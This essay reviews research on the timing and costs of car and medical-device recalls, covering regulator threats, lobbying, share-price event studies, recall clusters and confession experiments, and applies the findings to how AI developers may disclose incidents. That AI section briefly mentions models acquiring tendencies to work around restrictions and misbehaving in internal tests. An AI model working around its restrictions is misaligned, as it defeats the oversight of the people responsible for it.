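Two studies reach nearly opposite conclusions about why carmakers issue recalls before the government makes them. *Why Do Automakers Initiate Recalls?*, a working paper by Colak and Bray, concludes that they do it to head off further consumer complaints, and that the threat of a government order matters little. *Essays on Product Recall Decision and Effect*, Singh's 2021 doctoral dissertation, finds that carmakers were more likely to recall when they had reason to expect that NHTSA would act.

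Singh studied 23 car makes, such as Acura and Chevrolet, from 2003 to 2016, separately for seven types of part, such as the suspension and the fuel system. Each quarter, the maker and the regulator both decide whether to recall, without seeing the other's choice. Singh first estimated how likely each was to recall, given the complaints, crashes and other facts on record. Singh then tested whether a maker was more likely to recall when the estimated chance of a government order was higher.

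Makers were more likely to recall a product voluntarily when a government order was more likely. The coefficient of 6.722 implies that a rise of five percentage points in the chance of an order raises the odds of a voluntary recall by about 40%. The regulator, by contrast, didn't seem to adjust to what it expected the maker to do.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their disagreement, including which recalls they count. Singh left out recalls of parts that carmakers buy from outside suppliers, which made up 66% of recalls in the period. A faulty airbag from one supplier, Takata, led to recalls by 19 carmakers, and in such cases much of the decision is made outside the individual carmaker. Singh criticizes Colak and Bray for not separating recalls of suppliers' parts from other recalls. If carmakers have little say over recalls of suppliers' parts, including them could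 hide a response to the regulator.

The treatment of time is probably more important. A recall prevents complaints only in later quarters, but Singh's model treats each quarter separately, so a maker in the model gains nothing from preventing future complaints. The estimated chance of a government order is also calculated partly from complaints, so if makers really recall because they expect more complaints, Singh could mistake this motive for fear of the regulator.

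Singh's result also depends heavily on one variable, NHTSA's administrative expenses. Singh used it because separating the maker's motives from the regulator's required a variable that affects only the regulator. Because it is a single figure for the whole agency, anything else that changed over the same years, such as public anger at Toyota and General Motors, could distort the result. Singh's model also did not yet include information that makers and the regulator share privately, such as test results, and Singh warns that leaving it out can bias the estimates.

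The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. Complaints are the main reason NHTSA approaches a maker, so a maker that prevents complaints also prevents orders, and it may not distinguish between wanting to avoid one and wanting to avoid the other. In both studies, makers respond to hazards that customers can see and report. Singh found that more complaints, more crashes and complaints from more states all made a voluntary recall more likely. More crashes did not make a government recall more likely, which fits Rupp and Taylor's finding that the government starts the less hazardous recalls.

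Two of Singh's other results fit the idea that makers recall what they can handle easily. Makers with more dealers to carry out the repairs recalled more often. The regulator was less likely to order recalls of complex parts, perhaps because it is harder to establish what is wrong with an engine than with a headlight. The regulator may therefore have more trouble proving the defects that are expensive for makers to fix.

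### Lobbying and the news

Makers that act partly because they expect the regulator to act could also try to influence the regulator. A 2010 congressional report cited an internal Toyota document that listed a negotiated recall among the company's successes, with a saving of $100 million. That report prompted Singh to compare the lobbying expenses of 14 carmakers with their recalls from 2008 to 2016, of which 556 were voluntary and 80 were started by the government.

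Singh estimated that about $417,014 more in lobbying was associated with one fewer voluntary recall, and about $1.55 million more with one fewer government recall. An average recall covered 247,305 vehicles, so avoiding one would save the firm about $12 million at an assumed cost of $50 per vehicle. The drop in government recalls is more troubling because, if makers had merely become less willing to recall, the defects would have remained for NHTSA to find, and it should have ordered more recalls.

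The dollar figures deserve little confidence. In the raw data, firms that lobbied more also recalled more, presumably because large firms do more of both. The negative relationship depends on a statistical adjustment based on political donations by people living near the firms' headquarters and factories. Singh argues that when local residents donate more, politicians already hear local concerns and the firm needs to lobby less. If the donations have no other connection with recalls, as the adjustment requires, any change in recalls that goes with them must come through lobbying.

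But the donations predict lobbying only weakly. The usual test statistic is 5.34, and economists generally want at least 10, because a weak predictor can badly distort estimates. In Singh's other specifications, the estimated lobbying spending for one fewer voluntary recall ranges from about $290,000 to $490,000.

The main estimate also implies an implausibly large effect. General Motors spent about $2.8 million a quarter on lobbying and had fewer than three recalls a quarter of either kind. By Singh's estimate, it would have made nearly seven more voluntary recalls every quarter if it hadn't lobbied. The study gives some reason to suspect that lobbying reduces recalls, but not enough to estimate how much lobbying spending it takes to prevent one.

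Publicity, by contrast, seems to encourage voluntary recalls. In *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls*, Astvansh, Wang and Shi followed 22 carmakers from June 2009 to December 2020 (2,921 monthly observations). More news about the safety of a maker's cars led to more voluntary recalls, especially when the coverage was negative. Positive coverage did not change the effect, and good ratings from car reviewers weakened it. The effect appeared only for severe defects, and not for recalls that followed the opening of an investigation, where managers have less choice.

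A dangerous defect may cause both the news and the recall, so the three researchers used a statistical correction meant to isolate the influence of the news. It is also reassuring that they found no effect on involuntary recalls. But their definition may explain part of the difference between voluntary and involuntary recalls, because a recall counts as involuntary if a news story prompts NHTSA to open an investigation before the maker acts.

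In their review of recall research, Astvansh, Antia and Tellis noted that managers may hold back voluntary recalls for fear of looking incompetent to future employers. News coverage can reverse that incentive, because ignoring a defect that has already been reported looks worse than recalling the product. But in *Before It's Too Late*, a firm is more inclined to delay a recall if future media exposure would do more damage to its sales. Coverage may therefore speed up recalls for hazards the public already knows about, while giving firms a reason to keep other hazards quiet.

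### Hazards missing from the records

Hazards that nobody, including the firm, ever revealed are missing from the data in all these studies, and better statistics can't fix that. Researchers can compare early recalls with late ones, and voluntary recalls with forced ones, but they can't compare any of them with cases where a firm successfully concealed a hazard.

Recall records omit defects that firms hide and regulators never find, which can make firms look more open than they are. Suppose carmakers know of 200 defects and voluntarily reveal 120 of them, or 60%. If the regulator uncovers half of the remaining 80, the records contain 160 recalls, of which 75% are voluntary. If it uncovers only a tenth, they contain 128 recalls, of which 94% are voluntary, even though the firms are no more honest. A high share of voluntary recalls can therefore reflect a weak regulator as easily as responsible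 firms.

The regulator in the second case is realistic. Singh cites a former head of NHTSA, who said the agency had seven to nine people to look through 77,000 complaints, and an official audit that found it ignored 90% of them. The wording of complaints may also affect which hazards get attention. In Singh's data, government recalls were more common when complaints were shorter and more emotional, after controlling for the number of complaints and crashes. Singh suggests that hurried staff notice such complaints more easily.

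Average delays have the same problem. If a firm has hidden a defect for eight years, that delay isn't counted in the average until the defect becomes public, which may never happen. Published figures for time to recall therefore probably understate how long firms hide hazards, especially the kinds they hide best.

Geng and Shi compared recalls in China and the United States, which can reveal defects that a maker admitted in one country but not the other. Better dates would help measure delays. MotorBiscuit's *Car companies might intentionally report recalls late to help stock prices* reports that the researchers who studied recall clusters want NHTSA to make carmakers state when they first became aware of a defect, as the FDA already does for the firms it regulates. Firms would still supply the dates themselves, and only for defects they had reported.

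### What to expect of AI developers

The findings on cheap repairs suggest that AI developers will act fastest on problems they can fix by adding a filter or restoring an earlier version. It is less certain that they will disclose these problems quickly, because developers, unlike carmakers, can make repairs without telling anyone. They are most likely to disclose early when the fix is cheap and users would notice it anyway, or when customers have already complained about the problem.

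Developers will probably disclose design-level problems later. In AI, these are tendencies that a model acquired in training, such as working around restrictions. The developer may be able to remove them only by training the model again, which is expensive and may not work. The company that trained the model also can't easily blame anyone else. A company that builds a product on another firm's model can blame that firm, as a toy company can blame a careless supplier, and might report the same problem sooner.

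Rupp and Taylor's model suggests that some of these problems will go uninvestigated. A developer that sees an early sign of a tendency it couldn't afford to correct has little commercial reason to find out more. Developers short of money should be the least likely to investigate, because they may go out of business before they face the lawsuits.

AI developers are also likely to be slow to disclose problems that haven't yet hurt anyone. The toy evidence for this is ambiguous, since less dangerous toys may need less urgent recalls, but the car studies also suggest it. Whether carmakers recall to prevent complaints or because they expect the regulator to act, someone outside the firm has usually noticed the defect. When a model misbehaves in an internal test and nobody outside is affected, the developer has no complaints to prevent, and a regulator is unlikely to act on a problem it hasn't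 heard about.

The evidence on severity suggests that developers will also take longer to disclose their most serious incidents, even after an authority has begun asking questions. Some of that time will go into legitimate investigation. An outsider could judge whether the rest was justified only if the developer gave separate dates for when the incident happened, when the first internal alert was raised and when senior staff learned of it. Even then, a developer whose published incidents all show short delays may be prompt, or may be publishing only the incidents it caught early.

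## What a recall costs the firm in share price and sales

A firm deciding whether to disclose a hazard has to guess what the news will cost it. It can estimate the repair bill fairly easily, but not the other losses. Economists have tried to infer those losses from share prices, on the theory that investors put a value on them as soon as they hear of a recall.

### How an event study works

Suppose a carmaker worth $30 billion announces a recall. Over the two days around the announcement, its shares fall 0.8% while the stock market rises 1%. In the past, its shares have moved about 1.2% for every 1% move in the market, so without the recall they should have gained 1.2%. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return, or −2.0%. This implies that the recall cost shareholders $600 million. If the repairs will cost $100 million, investors apparently expect $500 million in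 other losses.

The abnormal return from a single recall is weak evidence of the recall's effect, because a carmaker's shares can easily move by 2% in two days for no obvious reason. Researchers therefore average the abnormal returns from many recalls, so that unrelated movements mostly cancel out. With 100 recalls and typical random movements of 2%, the average is accurate to within about 0.4 percentage points.

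The method also assumes that the recall surprised investors. If complaints had already made a recall look likely, some of the fall will have happened before the announcement, and the event study will miss it. The method further assumes that nothing else moved the shares at the same time, but other company news is common. *The Rationale for Regulation* (Marcus and Bromiley, 1988) found that on 56% of the days when the *Wall Street Journal* announced a major car recall, it also published other stories about the same company.

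### Whether shareholders lose more than the repair bill

Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, concluded that shareholders lose far more than the direct cost of a recall. Later authors disagree about the ratio for major car recalls, which Marcus and Bromiley give as nearly seven to one and Jovanovic (2020), in *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, gives as twelve to one. Jarrell and Peltzman took the result as good news for safety, since a firm that expects such losses has a strong reason to build safe cars. But once a defect exists, larger losses from disclosing it give the firm more reason to hide it.

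Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls that Jarrell and Peltzman had studied three years earlier. They corrected the classification of some and dropped any that overlapped with another recall. When a firm announces two recalls a week apart, a simple event study may count the same fall in its share price twice. According to *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices* (Stephan 2018), an undergraduate thesis that compares the two papers, these changes cut the sample from 63 recalls to 29 and the average loss from 2.48% to 0.31%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Only one of the 29 recalls had a significant effect by itself. Jarrell and Peltzman had also found that competitors' shares fell, but this result disappeared too.

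The reanalysis showed that the original finding was fragile, but 29 recalls are too few to show that shareholders lose nothing. In Stephan's data, abnormal returns over eleven days vary by roughly 5% from one recall to the next. If returns varied as much in Hoffer and his coauthors' data, their estimate is compatible with anything from a loss of about 2% to a gain of about 1.5%.

Marcus and Bromiley used a larger sample of 119 major recalls by the four big American carmakers, from four two-year periods between 1967 and 1983. Shares fell 0.72% over the day before and the day of the announcement, much as Jarrell and Peltzman would have predicted. But they rose 0.89% on the fifth and sixth trading days afterwards, and by the eighth day the loss had almost disappeared. Marcus and Bromiley were unsure whether this rebound was a real correction or chance.

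| Study | Recalls | Period around the announcement | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarrell and Peltzman | 63 | 5 days before to 5 days after | −2.48% |
| Hoffer and colleagues | 29 of the same recalls | 5 days before to 5 days after | −0.31% |
| Marcus and Bromiley | 119 | Day before and day itself | −0.72% |
| Marcus and Bromiley | 119 | 15 days before to 8 days after | −0.16% |
| Stephan | 201 | 5 days before to 5 days after | +0.3% |

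Share-price reactions also differed widely between firms. On the day of the announcement, Chrysler's shares fell by 1.09% on average and General Motors' by only 0.06%. Chrysler was close to bankruptcy for part of the period, and investors may have doubted that it could absorb another loss. The reaction was clearest in 1972–73 and 1977–78, which Marcus and Bromiley link to tougher law and enforcement. If they are right, a stricter regulator makes each recall more expensive for shareholders.

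Stephan's thesis covers recalls of more than 250,000 vehicles from 1980 to 2016 and finds no average effect on share prices in any of the five periods it tests. However, it leaves out Chrysler, the one company for which Marcus and Bromiley found a clear loss. It finds significant price movements around 26 of the 201 recalls, when chance alone would produce about ten, so some recalls evidently move share prices in one direction or the other, even if the average is close to zero.

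Barber and Darrough (1996), in *Product Reliability and Firm Value*, extended the evidence to 20 years and to six carmakers: Honda, Nissan, Toyota and the three largest American firms. They found that shareholders of the recalling company suffered notable losses on average, according to UC Davis' *Study Says Japanese Cars Have More Reliability Than U.S. Cars*. The longer period makes it less likely that one troubled firm or a few years of tough enforcement explains the losses. Rupp (2004), in *The Attributes of a Costly Recall*, used recalls from 1973 to 1998 and adjusted for how much each announcement surprised investors. He concluded that the indirect costs of car recalls are probably larger than the direct ones, which supports a milder version of Jarrell and Peltzman's claim.

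A car recall probably costs shareholders something beyond the repairs, but the typical loss is small, may not last, and falls mostly on vulnerable firms. Estimates from other industries vary even more. *Product recalls* (Bernon, Bastl and colleagues, 2018) lists earlier estimates of losses ranging from 0.4% to 10.57%. Its own sample of 296 recalls worldwide showed significant losses in the car and drug industries, and larger losses where the hazard was worse.

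Managers would have trouble learning the average effect of a recall from experience, because almost 40% of the recalls in Marcus and Bromiley's data came with a rise in the share price. Their fear of recalls may therefore come more from a few notorious cases than from the average. For example, when Firestone recalled tires used on the Ford Explorer, investors overreacted at first and the shares recovered as the actual costs became clearer, according to *Market overreaction to product recall revisited* (2004). Rival tire makers and carmakers gained.

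Jovanovic interprets the loss beyond direct costs as lost reputation, which he estimates at 8.3% of the value of American makers of transportation equipment. That estimate rests partly on Jarrell and Peltzman's disputed ratio. He also proposes taxing recalls heavily and subsidizing production so that firms take more care. In his model the public learns of every defect, but real firms can sometimes avoid such a tax by keeping quiet, and the tax would make disclosure more expensive.

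### Whether investors punish firms that act early

Bernon and his coauthors call a recall proactive if the firm acts before customers have reported any incident, and passive if the firm delays or tries to shift the blame. Chen, Ganesan and Liu found in 2009 that proactive recalls hurt a firm's share price more than passive ones did. One explanation is that investors know less about the defect than the firm does, so they take a proactive recall as a sign that the firm has found something serious.

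Other researchers have not consistently found that investors punish proactive recalls more than passive ones. Bernon and colleagues report that Zhao and others found the opposite in China. Bernon and colleagues could not confirm a difference in their own sample, although some proactive recalls came with a rise in the share price.

Proactive and passive recalls are hard to compare fairly. Firms may choose to act early on the defects that worry them most, in which case the defect, not the early action, causes the larger fall. Passive recalls are also less of a surprise. Suppose two firms each lose 2% of their value over identical defects. One announces a recall without warning and loses the full 2% that day. The other loses 1% when newspapers report customers' complaints and another 1% when it recalls the product. An event study of the announcement days would show the proactive firm losing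 twice as much, even though both firms' shareholders lost the same percentage overall.

Measuring returns over a longer period avoids part of this problem, and the results favor firms that act early. A study of car recalls from 2005 to 2015, described in Texas A&M (2017), found that large recalls depressed returns long after the announcement. The long-term damage was smaller when the firm had started the recall voluntarily and when it tried to put things right afterwards, although both made the short-term damage larger. MSI's *Long-term Effects of Product Recalls on Firm Value* reports a sample of 280 recalls and concludes that treating customers well also benefits shareholders. However, long-term returns are noisier because many other things affect a firm's share price over the following months. Well-run firms may also be both quicker to recall products and better investments.

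If these results hold, a manager has a reason to wait if she will be judged on this quarter's share price and a reason to act if she expects to hold her shares for ten years.

### Recall clusters

Waiting is even more attractive if a competitor might go first. *Hiding in the Herd* (Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues, 2022) examines 3,117 American car recalls from 1966 to 2013 to see whether one maker's recall triggers recalls by others, and whether investors punish the first firm more harshly.

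The paper starts with a model in which two firms each have a defective car on the market. Keeping the car on sale costs a firm money in every period, but the first firm to recall suffers a larger fall in its share price than the second. Suppose the penalty is 100 for recalling first and 60 for recalling second, and the rival has a 30% chance of recalling next month. Waiting a month reduces the firm's expected penalty from 100 to 88 (0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 100), so the firm waits as long as keeping the car on sale for another month costs it less than 12. Once the rival has recalled, the firm recalls at once, because the penalty for going second grows with time.

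To look for this pattern in real recalls, Mukherjee and his coauthors used a Hawkes process, a statistical model of self-exciting events, which are events that make more of the same likely for a while. Seismologists use such models for earthquakes and their aftershocks. For car recalls, the model has this form:

rate of recalls today = background rate + sum of θe^(−ωs) over recent recalls by other firms

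Here s is the number of days since the other firm's recall, θ is the initial boost a recall gives to the rate, and ω determines how fast the boost fades. The background rate depends on the firm, the calendar quarter, and the number, age and sales of the firm's models, so a general rise in recalls over the years does not count as excitement.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the background rate is 0.10 recalls a day and that one maker's recall a week ago is still adding 0.03. If a second maker announces a recall today, then under the model there is a 77% probability (0.10 divided by 0.13) that it would have happened anyway and a 23% probability that the first recall triggered it. The researchers used these probabilities to label recalls as leading, following or neither. The labels are estimates, since no record shows which recall prompted another.

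The study found 266 clusters, which contained 73% of all recalls. On average, a cluster formed after 16 days without a recall, lasted 34 days and contained 7.6 recalls after the first.

Even if recalls were spread evenly, about half would be expected to fall inside clusters, because the clusters, at 34 days each, cover about half of the 48 years. The actual share of 73% means that recalls came roughly two and a half times as often inside clusters as outside them. The pattern seems real, but any single recall has only a weak effect. A rival's recall five days earlier, the interval with the strongest effect, raised the chance of a recall by only 7.7% of its usual level.

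Mukherjee and his coauthors then ran an event study on the clustered recalls. From the day before the announcement to five days after it, shares fell by 0.89% for leading recalls and 0.22% for following ones. For a carmaker worth $30 billion, the average in their data, that difference is about $200 million. Firms that followed quickly saw a smaller fall than those that followed late. Among leaders, the fall was larger for those that announced after a long lull in recalls, and tended to be smaller when more firms followed them.

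Their headline result is that leading recalls carry a penalty up to 67% larger than following ones. The raw averages, 0.89% and 0.22%, differ by a factor of about four, so the 67% presumably comes from a comparison that adjusts for differences between firms and recalls. Such adjustments shrink the gap over the same seven days from 0.67 percentage points to between 0.11 and 0.15.

The penalty also fades, as it did in Marcus and Bromiley's much older data. Thirty days after the announcement, the average loss was 0.05% for leaders and 0.03% for followers, and neither differed significantly from zero. A firm that cares about its value next year therefore gains almost nothing by letting a rival announce a recall first. The incentive to wait exists mainly for managers who watch the share price from week to week, or who dread their company being the only carmaker in the news.

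### Why clusters form

ExpertFile's *Study of auto recalls shows carmakers delay announcements* (2021) quotes George Ball, one of the researchers, as saying that firms are "either consciously or unconsciously delaying" recalls until they can hide them among other firms' recalls. Recalls could also cluster because, when one maker recalls a car for faulty brakes, others may check their own brakes and find faults they hadn't known about, which would be good for safety.

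Followers seldom recall the same part as the leader, which suggests that clusters don't come from firms checking for the same fault. Only 81 of the 266 clusters (30%) included even one following recall of the same part. Brake recalls led 71 clusters, and 23 of those (32%) contained another brake recall. A random mix of followers would have included at least one brake recall about 70% of the time, because brakes made up 14% of all following recalls and brake-led clusters averaged 8.6 followers. Uneven cluster sizes would lower that figure, but probably not to 32%. Followers that recalled an unrelated part also escaped about as much of the penalty as those that recalled the same one.

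The timing also suggests that carmakers were acting on recalls they were already considering. The chance of a recall rose most five or six days after a rival's, and the effect was gone after about two weeks. A carmaker could hardly notice a new fault, trace its cause and decide to recall in under a week, but it could easily make a decision that was already pending. We would also expect a peak at five or six days if a rival's announcement prompted the decision and the carmaker then used the five working days it has to report.

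Most followers therefore probably knew of their defects already, but they may not have been delaying their recalls. A maker that planned to announce a recall at the end of the month may bring it forward to the 12th because a rival announced one on the 10th, so its customers hear sooner. The resulting cluster of recalls looks the same as one produced by firms that had waited for months.

Outside pressure could also lead several carmakers to issue recalls at about the same time, for example if a regulator presses them in the same weeks or there is a burst of news about car safety. The model accounts for differences between calendar quarters, but not for a wave of publicity that lasts only a month.

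Of Toyota's recalls, 31% set off a cluster, compared with 5% to 9% for other makers. Ball interprets this to mean that a firm with an excellent reputation gives rivals the best cover for their own recalls. But the difference could also arise because rivals take a fault at Toyota as a warning to recheck their own cars, or because Toyota's recalls attract a lot of press attention.

### A public date for first awareness

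Knowing when each follower learned of its defect would be the best way to separate these explanations. If most had known for months before the leader's recall, they were probably waiting for another firm to go first. If most found out in the weeks after it, the leader's recall probably prompted them to check their own products.

For comparison, Mukherjee and his coauthors obtained FDA records of drug and device recalls from 2003 to 2012. As Roddel explains, each record contains a defect awareness date, which the firm must supply, and the date the recall began, so anyone can calculate how long the firm took. The researchers argue that this makes delay harder to get away with. They want NHTSA to require the same awareness date for every car recall and to publish it as a searchable field in its online recall data.

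The proposal would take little extra work, since makers already send NHTSA a chronology of the events that led to each recall. Researchers, journalists and lawyers could then compare thousands of recalls without reading every chronology. They could easily spot a maker that repeatedly knew of a defect for a year and then announced the recall a few days after a competitor's.

It is harder to judge how much the rule would speed up recalls. Drug and device makers differ from carmakers in many ways besides the date they must report, so comparing them can't isolate the rule's effect. Firms could also choose a later date to look prompt. If an engineer suspects a defect in March, confirms it in June and persuades her managers in September, the firm could report September. The rule would need to define awareness, preferably as the first credible internal warning, and the regulator would have to check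 some of the dates against internal records.

### Sales, and the advantage of going first

Investors care about recalls largely because customers may stop buying. *Contagion in the Supply Chain* (Pupovac, Astvansh and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which a large recall sharply reduced near-term demand for the maker's products. Suppliers can suffer too, because they sell less to the maker and can't predict how long the slump will last.

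Kumar, Steven and Guntuka looked at sales as well as share prices in their study of car recalls from 2010 to 2015. They found that firms benefit from recalling later than their competitors, which seems to agree with Mukherjee's finding. But in *Recall Campaign Timing* they also found that the first firm in its sector to recall had an advantage in sales. The longer a maker took between notifying NHTSA and telling owners that a repair was ready, the worse the effect on the firm.

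So customers may reward the same firm that investors punish for going first. They may think better of a company that announces a recall before anyone forces it to, or they may have more time to forget the recall while competitors are still announcing theirs. The study covers only six years and one industry, and a maker confident of a quick repair may be more willing to go first, which would make going first look better than it is. Still, the result is a reason to expect firms that worry more about investors to disclose differently from firms that worry more about customers.

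### What carries over to AI developers

Several AI developers disclosed incidents within a few weeks of one another in the summer of 2026, which resembles a recall cluster. The car evidence suggests asking whether the later disclosures concern the same kind of failure as the first, and when each developer first knew. If the failures are of the same kind, the first disclosure may have prompted other developers to search their own logs, which is far quicker than testing brakes. A developer that had known for months looks much more like a carmaker that delayed its recall until others announced theirs, so as to draw less attention, than one that found the problem after reading about a competitor's. Readers can distinguish the two only if incident reports give a date of first awareness.

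Researchers will probably learn less from share prices about AI incidents than they have about car recalls. Private companies have no daily share price, and Anthropic was still private that summer. The large listed groups that develop AI do have one, but AI models are only part of their business. If an incident costs a $3 trillion group $3 billion, its shares should fall by 0.1%, but they may move by 1.5% on an ordinary day. A researcher would need about 900 such incidents to detect the average loss with reasonable confidence, so an event study that found no effect would not show that investors were indifferent.

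If a disclosure barely moves the group's share price, top management has little financial reason to suppress it, although the head of the AI division may have a strong personal reason to do so. Openness won't raise the share price much either.

A developer that depends almost entirely on its models is more exposed. Marcus and Bromiley's results for Chrysler suggest that bad news costs a firm most when its survival is in doubt. A private developer that must keep raising money could be in a similar position, even without a public share price. Its investors revalue it at each funding round, so disclosing an incident the week before a round would cost it more than disclosing it the week after. Developers would probably be most tempted to delay disclosure just before they raise money or sell shares to the public. Hiding a serious incident then is also especially risky, because investors who bought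 without knowing of it may sue.

After a company lists on the stock market, the pressure it faces depends partly on who controls it. Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026, with a structure that gives public shareholders almost no control. Fortune described it in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026). A trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. A company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

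Such a structure should make disclosure easier in one respect. If the shares fall after an incident report, shareholders can't replace the board, and the trustees lose no money. The directors can therefore wait for the shares to recover, as carmakers' shares usually did within a month. However, the founders and many employees own shares, and the company will still want a good price whenever it sells more.

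The structure also weakens shareholders who want more openness. If they discover that the company has hidden an incident, they can sell their shares or sue, but they can't vote out the people responsible. Founder control therefore reduces both the disclosure cost and the concealment penalty, and the recall studies don't show which falls further. Much would depend on the trustees, who can change the board and have no shares to protect, but can act only on incidents they hear about.

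## Experiments with managers and with the public

Carmakers take longer to recall cars with serious defects, but recall records can't show whether those defects are harder to diagnose or managers are more reluctant to admit them. Researchers can separate such causes in experiments by describing the same failure to everyone, varying one detail at random and seeing whether people's answers change. However, the participants aren't dealing with a real defect or risking their jobs.

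### Managers and an imaginary defect

In *The decision to recall* (2018), Ball, Shah and Donohue presented hypothetical recall decisions to 167 managers at a Fortune 500 medical device company. They chose which details to vary by interviewing regulators and people in the industry. They then repeated the experiment with 614 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks.

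Participants were less likely to recall a device if a physician could detect the defect before using it on a patient. They were more likely to recall it if they understood the defect's root cause.

A further experiment with 372 Mechanical Turk workers examined the reasons for these results. Participants' estimates of the harm to patients and the cost of the recall both helped explain why detectability mattered, and harm was more important. Cost also helped explain why knowing the root cause mattered. This evidence about reasons is weaker than the main result because participants reported their own estimates, which the researchers did not assign at random.

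Ball, who spent over a decade as a manufacturing manager at device companies, considers the reliance on physicians a bias. In The Conversation's *Recalls of medical devices and drugs are up*, he writes that the managers were unaware of it and that the companies involved now train decision-makers to avoid it. But some reliance is reasonable. If hospitals hold 1,000 faulty devices and physicians catch 95% of the faults, 50 patients are at risk instead of 1,000. A manager would be wrong to treat 50 as zero, or to assume a 95% catch rate without evidence. The experiment shows that managers consider how detectable a defect is, but it doesn't show that they give this too much weight.

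According to Medical Xpress' *Medical device managers rely on physicians to screen out defects* (2018), Donohue expects the same behavior wherever someone further along the supply chain, such as a car dealer, can check the product. Many users of AI models can also check the product. A developer may assume that programmers review the code its model writes and so see little need to announce that the model sometimes introduces security flaws.

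The root cause result helps explain why investigations take so long. A company that knows the cause can often recall fewer products. Suppose it has sold 50,000 devices in ten equal batches, and each device costs $200 to replace. If it acts before it knows the cause, it may have to replace them all for $10 million. If it waits and traces the fault to one batch, it pays $1 million, but patients keep using the faulty devices while it investigates. The FDA doesn't require companies to find the root cause before they recall. Shah said that most of the managers were technically minded and wanted to know why a device had failed before taking such an expensive step.

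AI developers also employ many technically minded people, and they can often see what a model did long before anyone can explain why. Managers who wait for a root cause may disclose some incidents very late or never.

Before the device managers decided whether to recall, they took a three-question test of whether they tend to rely on intuition or reflection. In a well-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball. The intuitive answer is ten cents, but the correct answer is five. Reflective managers chose a recall much less often, which Ball attributes to "analysis-paralysis". Intuitive managers' decisions varied with their gender, their work experience and how they saw their company's relationship with the FDA.

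The researchers couldn't assign managers a way of thinking, so reflective managers may also have differed from the rest in other ways. The hypothetical cases also had no known right answer. If some of the imaginary defects didn't justify a recall, the reflective managers may have made better decisions.

### Whether it helps to confess first

Trial lawyers speak of "stealing thunder" when a defendant reveals damaging evidence before the prosecution does. Fennis and Stroebe (2013), in *Softening the Blow*, describe experiments in which mock jurors trusted such defendants more and were less likely to find them guilty. They also describe a 1992 experiment by Baldwin, in which people who read that a politician had revealed his own scandal were almost as willing to vote for him as people who read about no scandal.

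Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen found in 2005 that people think better of a firm that announces its own crisis. Fennis and Stroebe later measured what people did as well as what they thought. They showed 65 Dutch students a news story about an invented drug company whose cholesterol drug caused headaches. In one version, the company revealed the side effect at a press conference. In the other, an outside agency exposed it. The students could then order a free health-check CD-ROM from the company. It was ordered by 20 of the 34 students (59%) who read that the company revealed the side effect itself, and by 4 of the 31 (13%) who read that the agency exposed it.

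With so few students, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 66 percentage points. The two stories differed in who found the side effect as well as who announced it, so some students may have judged the company more harshly for failing to notice a problem with its own drug.

The comparison also leaves out the possibility that nobody ever finds out. Suppose 80% of students would have ordered the CD-ROM if they had read nothing bad about the company. The company gets orders from 59% of students if it confesses. If it stays silent, it gets orders from 80% if it escapes exposure and 13% if it doesn't. Silence then wins more orders on average if the chance of exposure is below about 31%. In Baldwin's experiment, by contrast, confessing hurt the politician so little that it would be worthwhile even if exposure were unlikely. These experiments mainly measure the lost trust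 that forms part of the concealment penalty in the basic economic model.

### What a confession should contain

Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, tested what a confession should include. In their main experiment, 201 Canadian students read about an anti-corruption politician whose team had accepted a prohibited donation. Every version of the story said he had returned the money. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 9.

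| Who revealed the donation | Trustworthiness | Expertise | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| An oversight committee | 3.76 | 4.66 | 4.34 |
| The politician | 4.75 | 5.40 | 4.90 |
| The politician, explaining why he came forward | 5.63 | 6.24 | 5.75 |
| The politician, explaining how he found the problem | 5.73 | 6.08 | 5.66 |
| The politician, explaining both | 5.58 | 6.08 | 5.69 |

The researchers then combined this experiment with five others, some of them about a doctor who had harmed a patient, for a total of 1,573 students. Confessing still helped, but only slightly, with a correlation with trustworthiness of 0.13 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The equivalent figure for Fennis and Stroebe's CD-ROM orders is about 0.48. The lower figure is probably a better guide to the usual benefit, because it comes from far more people and includes experiments with weak results, which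 researchers often leave unpublished. In the combined data, explaining why or how still improved trustworthiness and credibility, but no longer improved expertise.

Vague confessions seem to do little to protect a reputation. In four experiments reported in *Stealing thunder* (Nguyen et al., 2021), people who confessed in great detail protected their reputation for honesty and the overall impression they made, while those who gave a general or moderately specific account gained only weak and limited protection. An AI developer that announces only that it has "identified and fixed an issue" should therefore expect little credit for coming forward.

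Developers often don't have the details in the first days after an incident. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues suggest that developers could still explain how they found the problem and why they are announcing it. This works only if the explanation reflects well on the developer. A developer that found the problem by luck, or came forward because an employee threatened to leak it, would gain less by saying so.

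People also give more credit to a confession if they think the secret would otherwise have stayed hidden, according to a 2018 study by Krylova and others that Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite. A developer could benefit from this when it reports an incident in its internal tests, which outsiders were unlikely to discover. But a company also risks the least by staying silent about such incidents, and the extra credit may be too small to change its decision.

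Lee (2016), in *Weathering the crisis*, found that confessing first, or stealing thunder, worked better when people weren't aware of the company's persuasive intent. In Lee's study, confessing didn't make the crisis seem less severe, although Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen had found that it did. If readers suspect that a developer is describing its model's misbehavior to advertise how powerful the model is, they may give the developer little credit for honesty.

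### How a firm's reputation changes the judgment

*Impact of Product-Harm Crises on Brand Equity* (Dawar and Pillutla, 2000) used a field survey and two laboratory experiments to study how customers react to a firm's handling of a dangerous product. Customers interpreted the response based on what they already expected of the firm, so the same response could help one firm's brand more than another's.

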